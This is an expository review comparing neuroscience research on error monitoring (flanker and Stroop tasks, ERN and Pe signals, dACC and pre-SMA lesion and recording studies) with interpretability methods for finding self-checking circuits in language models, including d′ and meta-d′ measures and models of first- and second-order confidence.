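# What brain-stimulation and lesion studies of error monitoring suggest for locating self-checking circuits in neural networks

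## Error monitoring in brains and in language models: the basic concepts

Error monitoring is the ability to tell one's own wrong responses from right ones without outside feedback, and to use that distinction to report or correct a mistake or behave differently afterwards. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with simple tasks in which a person or a monkey responds under time pressure. Neuroscientists have looked for the brain regions it depends on by testing patients with frontal lobe damage and by silencing or stimulating frontal regions in animals and volunteers.

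Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also catch some of their own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal signals behind this ability in two models. They took their central idea from research on human confidence. Comparing the two fields requires a common set of terms, most of which come from brain research.

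### The flanker task and its four measures

In the flanker task, a row of five arrows appears on a screen for about a tenth of a second. The participant presses a left or right key to match the middle arrow and ignores the four arrows around it, the flankers. On half of the trials, the flankers point the other way, which makes the participant more likely to press the wrong key.

Suppose the middle arrow points left and the flankers point right. The participant presses the right-hand key about 350 milliseconds (ms) after the arrows appear. Nobody tells her that this was wrong, but about 200 ms later she presses the left-hand key. On the next trial she responds a little more slowly than usual.

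Researchers can measure four things in that short episode. Error detection is registering the mistake internally. Correction is the second key press. Reporting is a deliberate signal that the last response was wrong, and post-error slowing is the delay on the following trial. To measure the last three separately, Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, gave people three versions of the task, each with 400 trials. One version asked only for the first response and measured slowing. Another asked participants to press a separate key with the other hand whenever they believed they had made a mistake, and the third asked them to correct errors as fast as possible. Modirrousta, Meek and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired trial-by-trial adjustment of cognitive control in obsessive compulsive disorder*, later used the same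 three versions. The healthy comparison groups in the two studies performed as follows.

| Measure | Modirrousta and Fellows: 19 people, mean age 59 | Modirrousta and colleagues: 10 people, mean age 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 68% | 90% |
| Time from error to correction | 223 ms | 217 ms |
| Errors reported | 64% | 93% |
| Time from error to report | 627 ms | 442 ms |
| Response time after an error | 490 ms | 463 ms |
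| Response time after a correct trial | 466 ms | 422 ms |

The groups correct errors at nearly the same speed but report very different shares of them. Age may be part of the reason. Reporting also requires more than correcting, because the person has to remember an extra rule and use the other hand. A low reporting rate is therefore weak evidence that someone failed to detect the errors. Corrections take about half as long as ordinary responses, which suggests that the person was already preparing the right answer when they pressed the wrong key.

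Researchers can't observe error detection directly, so they infer it from its effects, some of which appear very early. In *Error cancellation*, Foerster, Steinhauser and colleagues (2022) recorded the force of each key press continuously and compared wrong presses with right ones that had the same speed and peak force. The wrong presses were shorter, and the difference began within the first 100 ms, before the force peaked. This means some process was cutting the wrong movement short well before any correction or report.

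Post-error slowing is the hardest of the four to interpret. Slower responses after an error might reflect extra care or just the after-effect of surprise. LoTemplio, Silcox and colleagues (2026), in *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response*, note that slowing improves accuracy only under some conditions and that common ways of calculating it may be unreliable. They put more weight on accuracy after an error, which measures improvement directly.

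Much of the work on monkeys instead uses the stop-signal task. The animal responds to a "go" signal as fast as it can, but on a minority of trials a "stop" signal follows and it must withhold the response. Responding despite the stop signal is an error, and experimenters can make such errors more or less frequent by changing the delay between the two signals.

### Two voltages and the regions beneath them

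Electrodes on the scalp pick up two changes in voltage after a mistake. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative voltage over the front midline of the head that peaks within about 100 ms of the wrong response. The error positivity (Pe) follows roughly 200 to 500 ms after the response, further back on the scalp. Single trials are noisy, so researchers usually align many trials to the key press, average them, and compare the averages for errors and correct responses. Theorists disagree about what computation the ERN reflects.

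The Pe is more closely tied to awareness than the ERN is. Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, proposed that the Pe tracks the evidence for an error as it builds up, until the person has enough to conclude that she was wrong. The ERN can follow errors that people have not noticed, as in recordings cited by Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*.

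People can also be aware of an error without producing an ERN. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) used a version of the flanker task with letters and three response keys. The flankers always called for a different key from the target, and participants knew this. On a third of the trials, a mask hid the target completely. Participants who then pressed the flankers' key could work out that they had made an error, but they couldn't know the right answer. Most of the 33 participants could report these errors, and the reports came with a Pe but no ERN. The experiment also separates reporting an error from correcting it, since participants couldn't correct a response without knowing the right one.

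The division between an early automatic signal and a late conscious one is not perfectly clean. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, the Pe was larger for errors that people noticed, but the ERN tended to be larger for them too. In *Right but Still Lousy*, Löschner and Steinhauser recorded a Pe after correct responses that led to a bad outcome, so it is probably not a pure error signal. The link between these signals and later behaviour also depends on the method of analysis. LoTemplio and colleagues found that only the Pe predicted post-error slowing from trial to trial within the same person, while only the ERN predicted it when they compared people's averages. A signal that correlates with error awareness across people does not necessarily drive behaviour on a given trial.

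Human and animal studies both focus on the medial frontal cortex, the inner wall of the frontal lobes where the two hemispheres face each other. Its upper part includes the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA) and the supplementary eye field, which help to control hand and eye movements. The cingulate cortex lies below them, and the names for its parts have changed. Older papers, and many current ones on lesions and stimulation, call the region most involved in error monitoring the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC). Fu and colleagues prefer "midcingulate cortex" for roughly the same tissue and keep "anterior cingulate" for the part further forward, which is more involved in emotion and regulating the body. "Anterior cingulate" can therefore refer to different places in different papers.

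### Why a count of caught errors misleads

A participant who pressed the error key after every trial would catch all of her errors and would know nothing about her own performance. Any fair measure has to include the correct responses that she wrongly flags. The usual one is d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit here is an error the participant flags, and a false alarm is a correct response she flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A d′ of zero means she flags errors and correct responses at the same rate.

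Kumaran and colleagues showed the language model Gemma 3 27B its own answers to some 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Those rounded rates give a d′ of −0.47 + 2.05, or about 1.6; the exact figure was 1.67. A second model with the same d′ that said "wrong" more readily could reject 80% of its wrong answers, but it would also reject about 20% of its right ones. It would catch two and a half times as large a share of its errors without being any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

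Every lesion or stimulation study of error monitoring needs to distinguish a change in people's ability to detect errors from a change in their willingness to report them. If researchers count only reported errors, an intervention that makes people reluctant to press the error key will look like damage to error monitoring, and one that makes people generally doubtful will look like an improvement. Telling these cases apart requires false alarms (correct responses reported as errors), which are often scarce. In the reporting version of the task used by Modirrousta and Fellows, only seven of the 19 healthy participants ever flagged a correct response. Errors are also fairly few, since an error rate of around 8% yields about 32 in 400 trials.

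There are also objections to d′ itself. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that the formula assumes two normal distributions with equal spread, one for errors and one for correct responses. That is often reasonable for judgements about the outside world, but it fails for judgements about one's own answers, so a change in readiness to say "error" can still leak into the measure. (Their "hit" is a correct answer given with high confidence rather than a flagged error. Turning the definitions round in this way leaves d′ unchanged.)

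One alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct response. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC does not assume normal curves, but like d′ it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau therefore favour meta-d′, which expresses the quality of self-judgement in the same units as task performance. If meta-d′ is 70% of the task d′, then 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost in the self-judgement. In intervention studies, a patient group or a damaged network may therefore judge its own performance less accurately only because it does the task worse.

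### First-order and second-order confidence

It is puzzling that a system can choose an answer and then immediately conclude that it is wrong, because a system with good evidence for the alternative would presumably have chosen it in the first place. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, made this puzzle precise with a simple model of a choice between two options.

Let the true direction of a stimulus be d = +1 for right or d = −1 for left. The decision system receives a noisy sample of evidence, X_act, which follows a normal distribution centred on d with variance σ². It chooses right if X_act is above zero and left otherwise. Confidence is the probability that this choice was correct. In a first-order system the same sample supplies both the choice and the confidence. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

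P(right | X_act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_act/σ²))

If σ = 1 and the sample is −0.3, the probability of "right" is about 0.35, so the system chooses left with a confidence of 0.65. The system always picks the side that the sample favours, so its confidence can never drop below 0.5. Even when it is unsure, it therefore can't calculate that its choice was probably wrong.

The most modest way around this problem is to wait for more evidence after the choice. Suppose that a second, independent sample of +1.1 then arrives. Together the two samples put the probability of "right" at about 0.83. The system chose "left", so its confidence in that choice falls to about 0.17, and it detects an error. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model.

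Their second-order model is more general. It adds a separate confidence sample, X_conf, which has its own noise and is correlated with X_act to some degree ρ. The part of the system that judges confidence has no direct access to X_act, so it infers how likely the action is to be right from X_conf and the action taken, much as one person might judge another's answer. The action itself counts as evidence. In one of their simulations, confidence is still about 0.7 when X_conf is exactly neutral, because the judging part has learned that the actions are usually right. If ρ = 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the two samples are identical and the model reduces to the first-order case.

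In these simulations, error detection can get worse while task performance stays the same, either because the confidence sample becomes noisier or because it becomes more tightly coupled to the decision sample. A lesion could therefore impair monitoring without destroying any error signal, if it made the two samples no longer independent. In many experiments, confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials and falls with it on errors. All three models produce this pattern, including the first-order one, so the pattern alone is not evidence of error detection. A brain region or network component whose activity indicates lower confidence on error trials may be tracking only the difficulty of the decision.

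The model also does not specify the anatomy. X_conf may come from a separate pathway, a noisy copy of the decision signal, or the same neurons a moment later. So evidence that a system works in a second-order way does not by itself show that it has a dedicated place for checking.

For a language model, the first-order signal is the probability it assigned to the words of its answer as it produced them. When the model always picks the most probable next word, no alternative can outrank the chosen one at that step, so these probabilities alone cannot show that another answer was better. The floor of 0.5 does not apply because there are thousands of possible words rather than two, but the logic is the same. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models have a second signal that can conflict with the first.

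### The parts of a language model and the tools for studying them

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's layers in turn reads the stream and adds its output to it, so later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless something cancels it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and then a block of artificial neurons processes the result at each position separately.

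Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which helps experimenters work out when information arose. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the line break straight after the model's answer. That position has access to the question and the answer but not to the later instruction to check the answer, so any information it holds about correctness must have arisen before that instruction.

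Individual numbers in the residual stream seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called latents, are often easier to interpret, though each one may not stand for a single idea. The table lists latents and the other main tools next to the closest methods in brain research.

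| Tool | What the researcher does | Closest brain method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as "this answer is wrong", from internal activity | Decoding errors from scalp voltages or recorded neurons |
| Sparse-autoencoder latents | Splits mixed activity into separate patterns | Spike sorting, which separates the neurons picked up by one electrode |
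| Ablation | Removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average | A lesion, or temporary silencing with a drug or cooling |
| Activation patching | Copies activity from one run of the network into another | No close match; stimulation cannot replay a recorded state exactly |
| Activation steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activity while the network runs | Microstimulation through an electrode and, more loosely, magnetic stimulation |

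The resemblances are rough. Ablation is exact and reversible, unlike a stroke, but setting a component to zero can push later layers into a state that never occurred in training. The network may then fail because that state is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks the information the component provided. Replacing the component's output with its average is usually less disruptive. Probes also require caution because they can detect information in the network's activity that the network doesn't use.

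### What would count as a self-checking circuit

A self-checking circuit is a set of components whose activity distinguishes the system's own errors from its correct outputs. The system must also use that activity to report or correct errors, or to adjust its behavior. Recordings and probes can show that the activity makes this distinction, but not that the system uses it. Kumaran and colleagues found token positions where a probe could predict the model's verdict on its answer, although in their tests the activity there had no causal effect on that verdict.

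Testing the second condition requires an intervention, which can show whether a component is necessary or sufficient for an ability. A component is necessary if removing it impairs the ability, and sufficient if activating or restoring it brings the ability about with the rest of the system in place. If an error signal arises only when two components are both active, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either component can carry the signal on its own, each is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who removes them one at a time will find no impairment. This redundancy is a practical problem in both brains and networks. In the models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the last token of the answer and the line break after it shared the evaluative signal, and showing this required removing both.

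Many components are also necessary for error detection without being specific to it. Removing a network's first layer would abolish error detection along with everything else, and a patient who cannot see the arrows cannot monitor her responses to them. A component that stores the facts needed for the answer is a harder case, because a model that loses those facts will both answer and check worse. Researchers therefore look for a dissociation, in which the intervention should lower d′ for the system's own errors but leave task performance unchanged.

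Tests of sufficiency can mislead in a similar way. A current that makes someone press the error key more often may have affected the person's hand or general willingness to press. Likewise, a steering direction that makes a model write "that was wrong" may only have made that phrase more likely in general. If the intervention has restored or strengthened error monitoring, the extra reports should occur mainly on trials with actual errors.

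## Where error signals are recorded, and what recording leaves open

Electrodes inside the brain can show which cells change their firing after a mistake, and in what order. Most such recordings come from macaque monkeys and from patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures begin. The recordings gave later experimenters their main targets, the pre-SMA and the dACC, but they do not show what those areas compute or whether behaviour depends on the signals.

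### Neurons that change their firing after errors

Physiologists have found single neurons that signal errors in both monkeys and people. In monkeys, these neurons are in the supplementary eye field, the pre-SMA, the dACC and the supplementary motor area (SMA), just behind the pre-SMA; in people, they have been found in the pre-SMA and the dACC. According to Fu and colleagues, their firing changes most about 100 ms after a wrong movement of an eye, an arm or a finger. The change is timed to the muscle contraction rather than to anything on the screen, and it begins before any feedback.

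Much of the human evidence comes from *Single neuron correlates of error monitoring* (2019), an experiment with 29 patients. They did the Stroop task, in which a person presses a button for the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. Feedback appeared on the screen one second after each press. Within that second, 134 of 399 dACC neurons (34%) and 198 of 431 pre-SMA neurons (46%) fired differently after errors than after correct responses. About a quarter of these dACC neurons and 40% of these pre-SMA neurons fired less after errors, and the rest fired more. Their average AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, so a typical error neuron only weakly distinguishes errors from correct responses on a single trial. Detecting errors reliably would require combining signals from many of these neurons.

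The signal does not seem to depend on feeling the movement. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2022) describes a patient with no bodily sensation from the chin down who still produced a normal ERN. The usual explanation is that the brain sends a copy of each motor command to the regions that monitor it.

### The pre-SMA leads and the dACC follows

Depth electrodes also pick up an ERN inside the brain. In people, it peaks in the pre-SMA about 100 ms after the button press and in the dACC at about 130 ms. Neurons in the two areas show the same order, with a gap of about 55 ms. Monkeys show a similar delay between the supplementary eye field and the cingulate, although those recordings come from separate experiments. On trials when the pre-SMA signal is larger or later than usual, the dACC signal tends to be larger or later too.

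Fu and colleagues also report a stronger finding, which Francesca Bonini and colleagues published in *Science* in 2014. When electrodes cover both the SMA and the cingulate, the cingulate signal appears only after a signal in the SMA. Inserm, the French medical research institute, presented the SMA as the node that evaluates actions and detects errors in *Identification of the neuronal network that controls our actions and errors* (2014).

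Vidal and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2014 study, explain, however, that only two of the patients had electrodes further forward. Those electrodes were in the orbitofrontal cortex and in a part of the cingulate well in front of the dACC, where the signals came 200 to 350 ms after the muscle became active. The finding that one signal always precedes the other therefore rests on two people and does not concern the dACC. The Stroop experiment is better evidence for the order of signals in the pre-SMA and the dACC.

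More than one wiring diagram could explain why the error signal consistently appears in the pre-SMA before the dACC. The pre-SMA may detect the error and pass the result to the dACC, as Fu and colleagues believe, or a third region could send a copy of the motor command to both, with a longer delay on the path to the dACC. Trial-by-trial correlations fit either arrangement.

### Why scalp voltages cannot fix a source

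Before these recordings, most researchers placed the source of the ERN in the cingulate. In 1994, a single simulated current there was enough to reproduce the pattern of voltages on the scalp. As late as 2012, Yeung and Summerfield wrote in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that converging evidence had identified the anterior cingulate as the source.

Many arrangements of current in the brain give the same scalp map. Suppose an electrode picks up 1 microvolt for each unit of current from source A and half a microvolt for each unit from source B. A reading of 10 microvolts fits A at 10 and B at 0, A at 5 and B at 10, or A at 15 and B at −10, with B cancelling part of A. Extra electrodes rule out some combinations, but the brain has far more possible sources than a cap has electrodes, so researchers have to add assumptions, such as a limit on the number of sources, to get a single answer.

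Anatomy makes this worse because whether two currents add or cancel depends on how the cortex that produces them is folded, and the folding differs between people. About 70% of people have an extra groove above the main cingulate one, which changes the direction of the local currents.

Differences between scalp maps can also mislead. Vidal and colleagues simulated a negative source in the medial frontal cortex and a positive one in the parietal cortex. When they halved the strength of the frontal source, its negative patch moved forward on the scalp, although neither source had moved. A mathematical filter that sharpens the map returned the patch to its original position. The filter probably cannot separate the pre-SMA from the dACC, because one lies almost directly above the other. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, is too slow to separate two signals 40 ms apart.

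Depth electrodes can locate the source of an error signal more precisely than scalp electrodes. In one of Bonini's patients, two contacts in the upper and lower SMA recorded mirror-image voltages, which places the source between them. Even so, researchers disagree about how much each region contributes to the scalp ERN. Vidal and colleagues note that the pre-SMA is closer to the skull and produces the larger signal. Fu and colleagues cite models in which the cingulate groove contributes most, because its currents point towards the scalp. If both regions contribute, a smaller ERN after brain damage could mean that a source has been lost or that the remaining currents now cancel differently.

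### Three accounts of what the signal computes

In the oldest account, the ERN is a mismatch signal. People often respond before they have finished processing the stimulus. As processing continues, the brain works out the right response, compares it with a copy of the command it has just sent, and registers an error if the two differ.

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (2004), argued that no such comparison is necessary. In their account the ERN reflects conflict, meaning that two incompatible responses are active at once:

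Conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activity levels of two response units, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, which is negative because competing responses inhibit each other. Activity below zero counts as zero. With only two responses, conflict is the product of their activities multiplied by a constant, which the example below leaves out.

Suppose the wrong response has an activation of 0.8 at the key press and the right one has 0.1. Conflict, the product of the two, is then 0.08. The stimulus continues to drive the right response, and if that response reaches 0.6 while the wrong one is still at 0.8, conflict rises to 0.48. It falls again once the right response suppresses the wrong one. After a correct key press, further processing only strengthens the response already made, so conflict stays near zero. In the simulation of the flanker task, the difference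 in conflict between errors and correct responses peaked 80 ms after the response, close to the timing of a real ERN.

They then tested whether conflict alone could detect errors, with a simple detector that raised an alarm when conflict after the response passed a threshold. In a simulation with 90 errors and 910 correct responses, the detector at one threshold caught 75% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct responses. That is a d′ of about 2.4, but because errors were rare, only 62% of the alarms were correct. When the detector ignored roughly the first 100 ms, which gave leftover conflict on correct trials time to die away, it caught 95% of errors and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. If brains work this way, a search for a separate module that checks responses against a stored right answer would fail, because the necessary information lies in the competition between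 responses.

In the third account, which Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002, the ERN reflects an outcome that is worse than expected. The basic quantity is a prediction error:

prediction error = outcome − expected outcome

Someone who expects a response to be worth 0.9 and then finds that it will bring 0 has a prediction error of −0.9. If she makes mistakes half the time and expects only 0.5, the same mistake gives an error of −0.5. Holroyd and Coles proposed that the cingulate receives this error signal rather than computing it. In their account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, compute the error and send it to the cingulate through neurons that release dopamine. The cingulate then uses it to improve later choices.

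### Which observations separate the accounts

All three accounts predict a larger negative voltage after errors than after correct responses. The conflict and prediction-error models also reproduce the smaller ERN that follows errors on rare stimuli. The accounts differ on other observations.

| Observation | Mismatch | Conflict | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative wave before correct responses when the flankers conflict | Not predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |
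| Similar negative wave after bad news from outside | Needs an added step | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Small negative wave just after correct responses | Not predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Most error neurons do not respond to conflict before the response | Compatible | Hard to explain | Compatible |

The first row gives the best evidence for conflict. Yeung and colleagues recorded scalp voltages during the flanker task and found that the earlier wave came 144 ms before the ERN, exactly as in their simulation. The estimated sources of the two waves were 1.1 cm apart, which is within the usual range of variation, but such estimates have the weakness described above.

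Single-neuron recordings suggest the opposite. According to Fu and colleagues, most human error neurons do not respond to conflict, and most conflict neurons do not respond to errors. This alone does not rule out a detector like the one in the simulation, since cells that carried its alarm would also not fire until after the response. But most conflict neurons also do not signal conflict after an error, which is when the detector would have to use that signal.

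The main problem for the prediction-error account is timing. Dopamine neurons conduct at about 0.55 metres per second, and their path to the medial frontal cortex is about 56 mm long, so a signal takes roughly 100 ms to arrive, when the ERN is already at its peak. Error neurons in the supplementary eye field of monkeys are also distinct from neurons that respond to gained or lost rewards. But many error neurons in the cingulate respond to a missing reward too, so the account may be closer to the truth there.

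The mismatch account has its own timing problem. Yeung and colleagues point out that the ERN begins while the wrong response is still the more active one, before the brain has settled on the right answer. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that the comparison uses a prediction of the right action, which the brain forms from the task's goals.

In an experiment by Dumsky and colleagues, people recognised their errors without knowing the right answer, and showed no ERN. The mismatch and conflict accounts can explain this, because both require the brain to represent the right response, either to compare it with the actual response or for the two to compete. The prediction-error account has more trouble, because the participants knew they had failed, though that knowledge may have come too late to produce an ERN.

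If the small wave after correct responses is a weaker ERN, it is a problem for all three accounts. Vidal and colleagues think it is a weaker ERN, because both waves appear to come mainly from the SMA and pre-SMA. In one experiment they review, 80% of trials called for one hand. Correct responses with the other hand produced a wave almost as large as the one after errors, which suggests that surprise matters as well as accuracy.

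They tentatively propose that the SMA and pre-SMA evaluate each response, and that the cingulate reacts only when this signal passes a threshold or when external feedback is negative. The evidence that the cingulate gives no signal on correct trials rests largely on one published example. *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production* (2024), a brain-imaging study, fits the general idea. The pre-SMA was active when speakers monitored either their internal speech or what they had said aloud, while the cingulate region was active only in the second case.

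### Monitoring, control or by-product

A neuron that fires after errors may be detecting them, helping to adjust later behavior, or responding to something that accompanies errors, such as surprise or frustration. The 2024 review *Cognitive Control* treats errors, conflict, context and outcomes as separate signals that the brain may monitor. A wrong key press in the flanker task usually involves several of these signals at once.

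Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009), in *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, found that the same cells were involved in detecting errors and preparing for the next trial. They trained two monkeys on a version of the Stroop task with coloured fruit. A black screen followed each error, and a warning cue announced each new trial. Of 372 cingulate neurons, 79 responded both to the outcome and to the next warning cue. The response to the cue was stronger after an error (23.6 against 19.8 on the paper's measure of firing rate), and the monkeys' error rate was 24.2% after an error, compared with 28.7% after a success. The neurons may have helped the monkeys to prepare. But if the black screen made the animals more alert, both the firing and the accuracy would rise without one causing the other. Because the screen announced each error, the experiment also provides little evidence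 about errors that an animal detects for itself.

Human recordings also leave open whether the recorded region causes the adjustment that follows an error. Patients who did the Stroop task slowed down more after trials in which the activity of dACC error neurons more closely matched the local ERN. The pre-SMA showed no such link, which suggests that the dACC is more directly involved in control. *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following errors* (2019) reports that attention shifts so soon after the ERN that the medial frontal cortex may trigger the shift directly. But a region that only received a copy of the signal could show the same correlations, much as some activity in language models predicts a verdict without affecting it.

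Interventions can test some of these possibilities. Fu and colleagues predict that damage to the pre-SMA and its neighbours would abolish the error signal, whereas damage to the dACC would spare error detection but impair learning from it. Under the prediction-error account, detection should also survive dACC damage, because it occurs in the basal ganglia. Distinguishing the two accounts would require disrupting the pre-SMA or the dopamine pathway as well.

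## Patients with frontal damage

Studies of patients with brain damage can test whether behaviour depends on the medial frontal cortex. If people who have lost the dACC still notice, correct and adjust to their errors, those abilities do not require it. Suitable patients are rare, because strokes seldom affect only the artery that supplies the inner wall of the frontal lobes. When they do, the damage often spans more than one of the dACC, the pre-SMA and the nerve fibres beneath them. Many of the studies therefore have fewer than ten patients, whose lesions differ in size and position.

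### Slow corrections after dACC damage

In *Dissociation between conflict detection and error monitoring in the human anterior cingulate cortex* (2002), Swick and Turken described one patient with a small lesion of the dACC. In a version of the Stroop task, conflict between word and colour affected this patient in the usual way. But the ERN was smaller than normal, and the patient corrected slightly fewer errors than healthy people, though slowing after errors was normal. The result suggests that coping with conflict and monitoring errors rely on different tissue. However, an ability can also look spared because the test for it is less sensitive, and a single patient can't rule that out.

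Modirrousta and Fellows tested five patients whose strokes had all damaged the dACC and the cingulate just in front of it. Three had damage only on the left side. The other two had damage on both sides that extended to the frontal pole and the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Each stroke had happened at least six months earlier. The patients did the same three versions of the flanker task as the 19 healthy people.

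The patients were slower than the healthy group, so they saw the arrows for 250 ms instead of 100 ms and had longer to respond. This brought the error rate in both groups to about 8%, but the two groups no longer did exactly the same task.

| Measure | Patients | Healthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 66% | 68% |
| Time from error to correction | 709 ms | 223 ms |
| Errors reported (four patients) | 43% | 64% |
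| Time from error to report | 776 ms | 627 ms |
| Slowing after an error | 54 ms | 24 ms |

The patients corrected nearly the same share of their errors as the healthy group but took more than three times as long. They took longer to correct an error than to make an ordinary response, which averaged about 600 ms. They may have had to work out the answer again, whereas healthy people seem to have it ready. All five patients were slow to correct their errors, and the difference between the groups remained when the researchers measured correction times relative to each person's usual speed.

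Modirrousta and Fellows concluded that the dACC is necessary for anticipating an error while the response is under way, and that a slower route detects errors afterwards. They left open whether dACC damage delays detection itself or only the fast corrective movement.

They then looked for the same deficit in conscious judgement. Participants saw letters one at a time and pressed one of two keys, "certain" or "somewhat certain", whenever a letter matched the one shown two places earlier. Healthy people chose "somewhat certain" for 70% of their false presses and 15% of their correct ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. The patients chose it for 14% of their false presses and 17% of their correct ones, so their d′ was close to zero.

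The contrast is large, but only three patients and four healthy people made enough false presses to be included. The ten healthy people who took this test averaged 0.9 false presses each, so the 70% comes from nine errors at most. The patients averaged 16.4, so they were also much worse at the task. Poor memory could produce the same confidence, because someone who misremembers the earlier letter has little reason to doubt the answer.

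### Control tasks and the meaning of "intact"

Reporting an error is a second task, so a patient who has trouble doing two things at once would seem unable to detect errors. To check for this, Modirrousta and Fellows made the frame around the arrows blink for 15 ms on a fifth of the trials. Participants responded to the arrows as usual, then pressed a separate key with the other hand if they had seen a blink. Both groups reported 81% of the blinks, the patients in 994 ms and the healthy group in 969 ms. A general problem with dual tasks therefore probably doesn't explain the slow corrections.

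But the blink task is more like the reporting version than the correcting one. To correct an error, a person has to use the same hand to reverse the movement she just made. A patient who found such reversals difficult would manage the blink task and still correct errors slowly. The pre-SMA helps control hand movements, and the researchers could not rule out damage to it or its connections.

They also described error reporting as unaffected, because the difference between 43% and 64% was not significant. With four patients, a nonsignificant difference means little. The published averages and test result imply a 95% confidence interval from 50 percentage points fewer reports than the healthy group to 8 points more. In groups of this size, a gap had to reach almost 30 points to be significant. The two groups' correction rates look much more similar, but they varied so much between patients that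 the interval for their difference also extends about 30 points either way. Only two patients ever flagged a correct response as an error, so there were too few false alarms to distinguish a weaker ability to detect errors from a reluctance to report them.

### Errors reported without a normal ERN

Three of the four patients who did the reporting task had damage on only one side, and nobody recorded their scalp voltages, so the healthy side may still have produced an ERN. In 2012, Løvstad and colleagues found a normal ERN in two people with one-sided dACC damage. To test whether people need the ERN to notice their errors, researchers had to measure the ERN and error awareness in the same patients.

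In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) studied seven men who had survived burst aneurysms. The men had damage to the rostral anterior cingulate, which lies in front of the dACC, and to the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Six had damage on both sides. The study compared them with two groups of seven people, one healthy and one with damage of similar volume outside the frontal lobes. The second group controls for the general effects of brain damage.

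Everyone did 512 flanker trials and said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong) after each response. Because participants judged every response, the researchers could count false alarms as well as hits. They used both to calculate A′, a measure related to AUROC on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Rostral cingulate damage | Damage outside the frontal lobes | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
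| Voltage around an error (microvolts) | −3.7 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| Voltage around a correct response (microvolts) | −1.9 | +4.4 | +5.2 |
| Difference (microvolts) | −1.8 | −10.6 | −9.6 |
| Accuracy of verdicts (A′) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gain in accuracy after an error (percentage points) | −1.8 | +3.5 | +3.7 |

In the cingulate patients, errors still produced a negative voltage, but correct responses now produced one too, so the voltage no longer clearly separated the two. If this voltage made people aware of their errors, the patients would have called many of their correct responses wrong, but they judged their responses as well as the other groups did. Their Pe did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

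Maier and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Damage might have weakened every brain potential, but the P300, a response to the arrows themselves, was similar in the two patient groups. The cingulate patients were also slower when the arrows conflicted, so the researchers repeated the comparison on trials with matching response times. The difference between errors and correct responses was still smaller in the cingulate patients (−2.6 microvolts) than in the other patients (−10.7 microvolts).

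They suggest that people without a normal ERN notice errors by registering an internal tendency to correct the response. The patients did make spontaneous corrections as often as the others. This can't be the only way to notice errors, however, because participants in the masking experiment by Dumsky and colleagues recognised errors without knowing the right answer.

After a mistake, the patients slowed down as much as the other groups but, unlike them, did not become more accurate. Fu and colleagues predict a similar pattern for dACC damage, although the lesions here were further forward. The result depends on six patients, since the seventh corrected every error and had to be left out. One of the two group comparisons only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The result also doesn't show that the weak ERN caused the lack of improvement, because the damaged region may contribute separately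 to the ERN and to the improvement in accuracy.

"Intact" may overstate the result here too. All three groups scored close to the maximum on A′, so a modest loss of awareness might appear only in a harder task.

### Damage outside the cingulate also changes the ERN

A weak ERN is not a reliable sign of cingulate damage, because damage elsewhere can also weaken it. In *Prefrontal-cingulate interactions in action monitoring* (2000), Gehring and Knight studied patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The difference in ERN between errors and correct responses was smaller than normal in these patients. Gehring and Knight proposed that the dACC generates the ERN but relies on the lateral cortex to specify which response the task requires. Without that information, the dACC would react to every response as a possible error.

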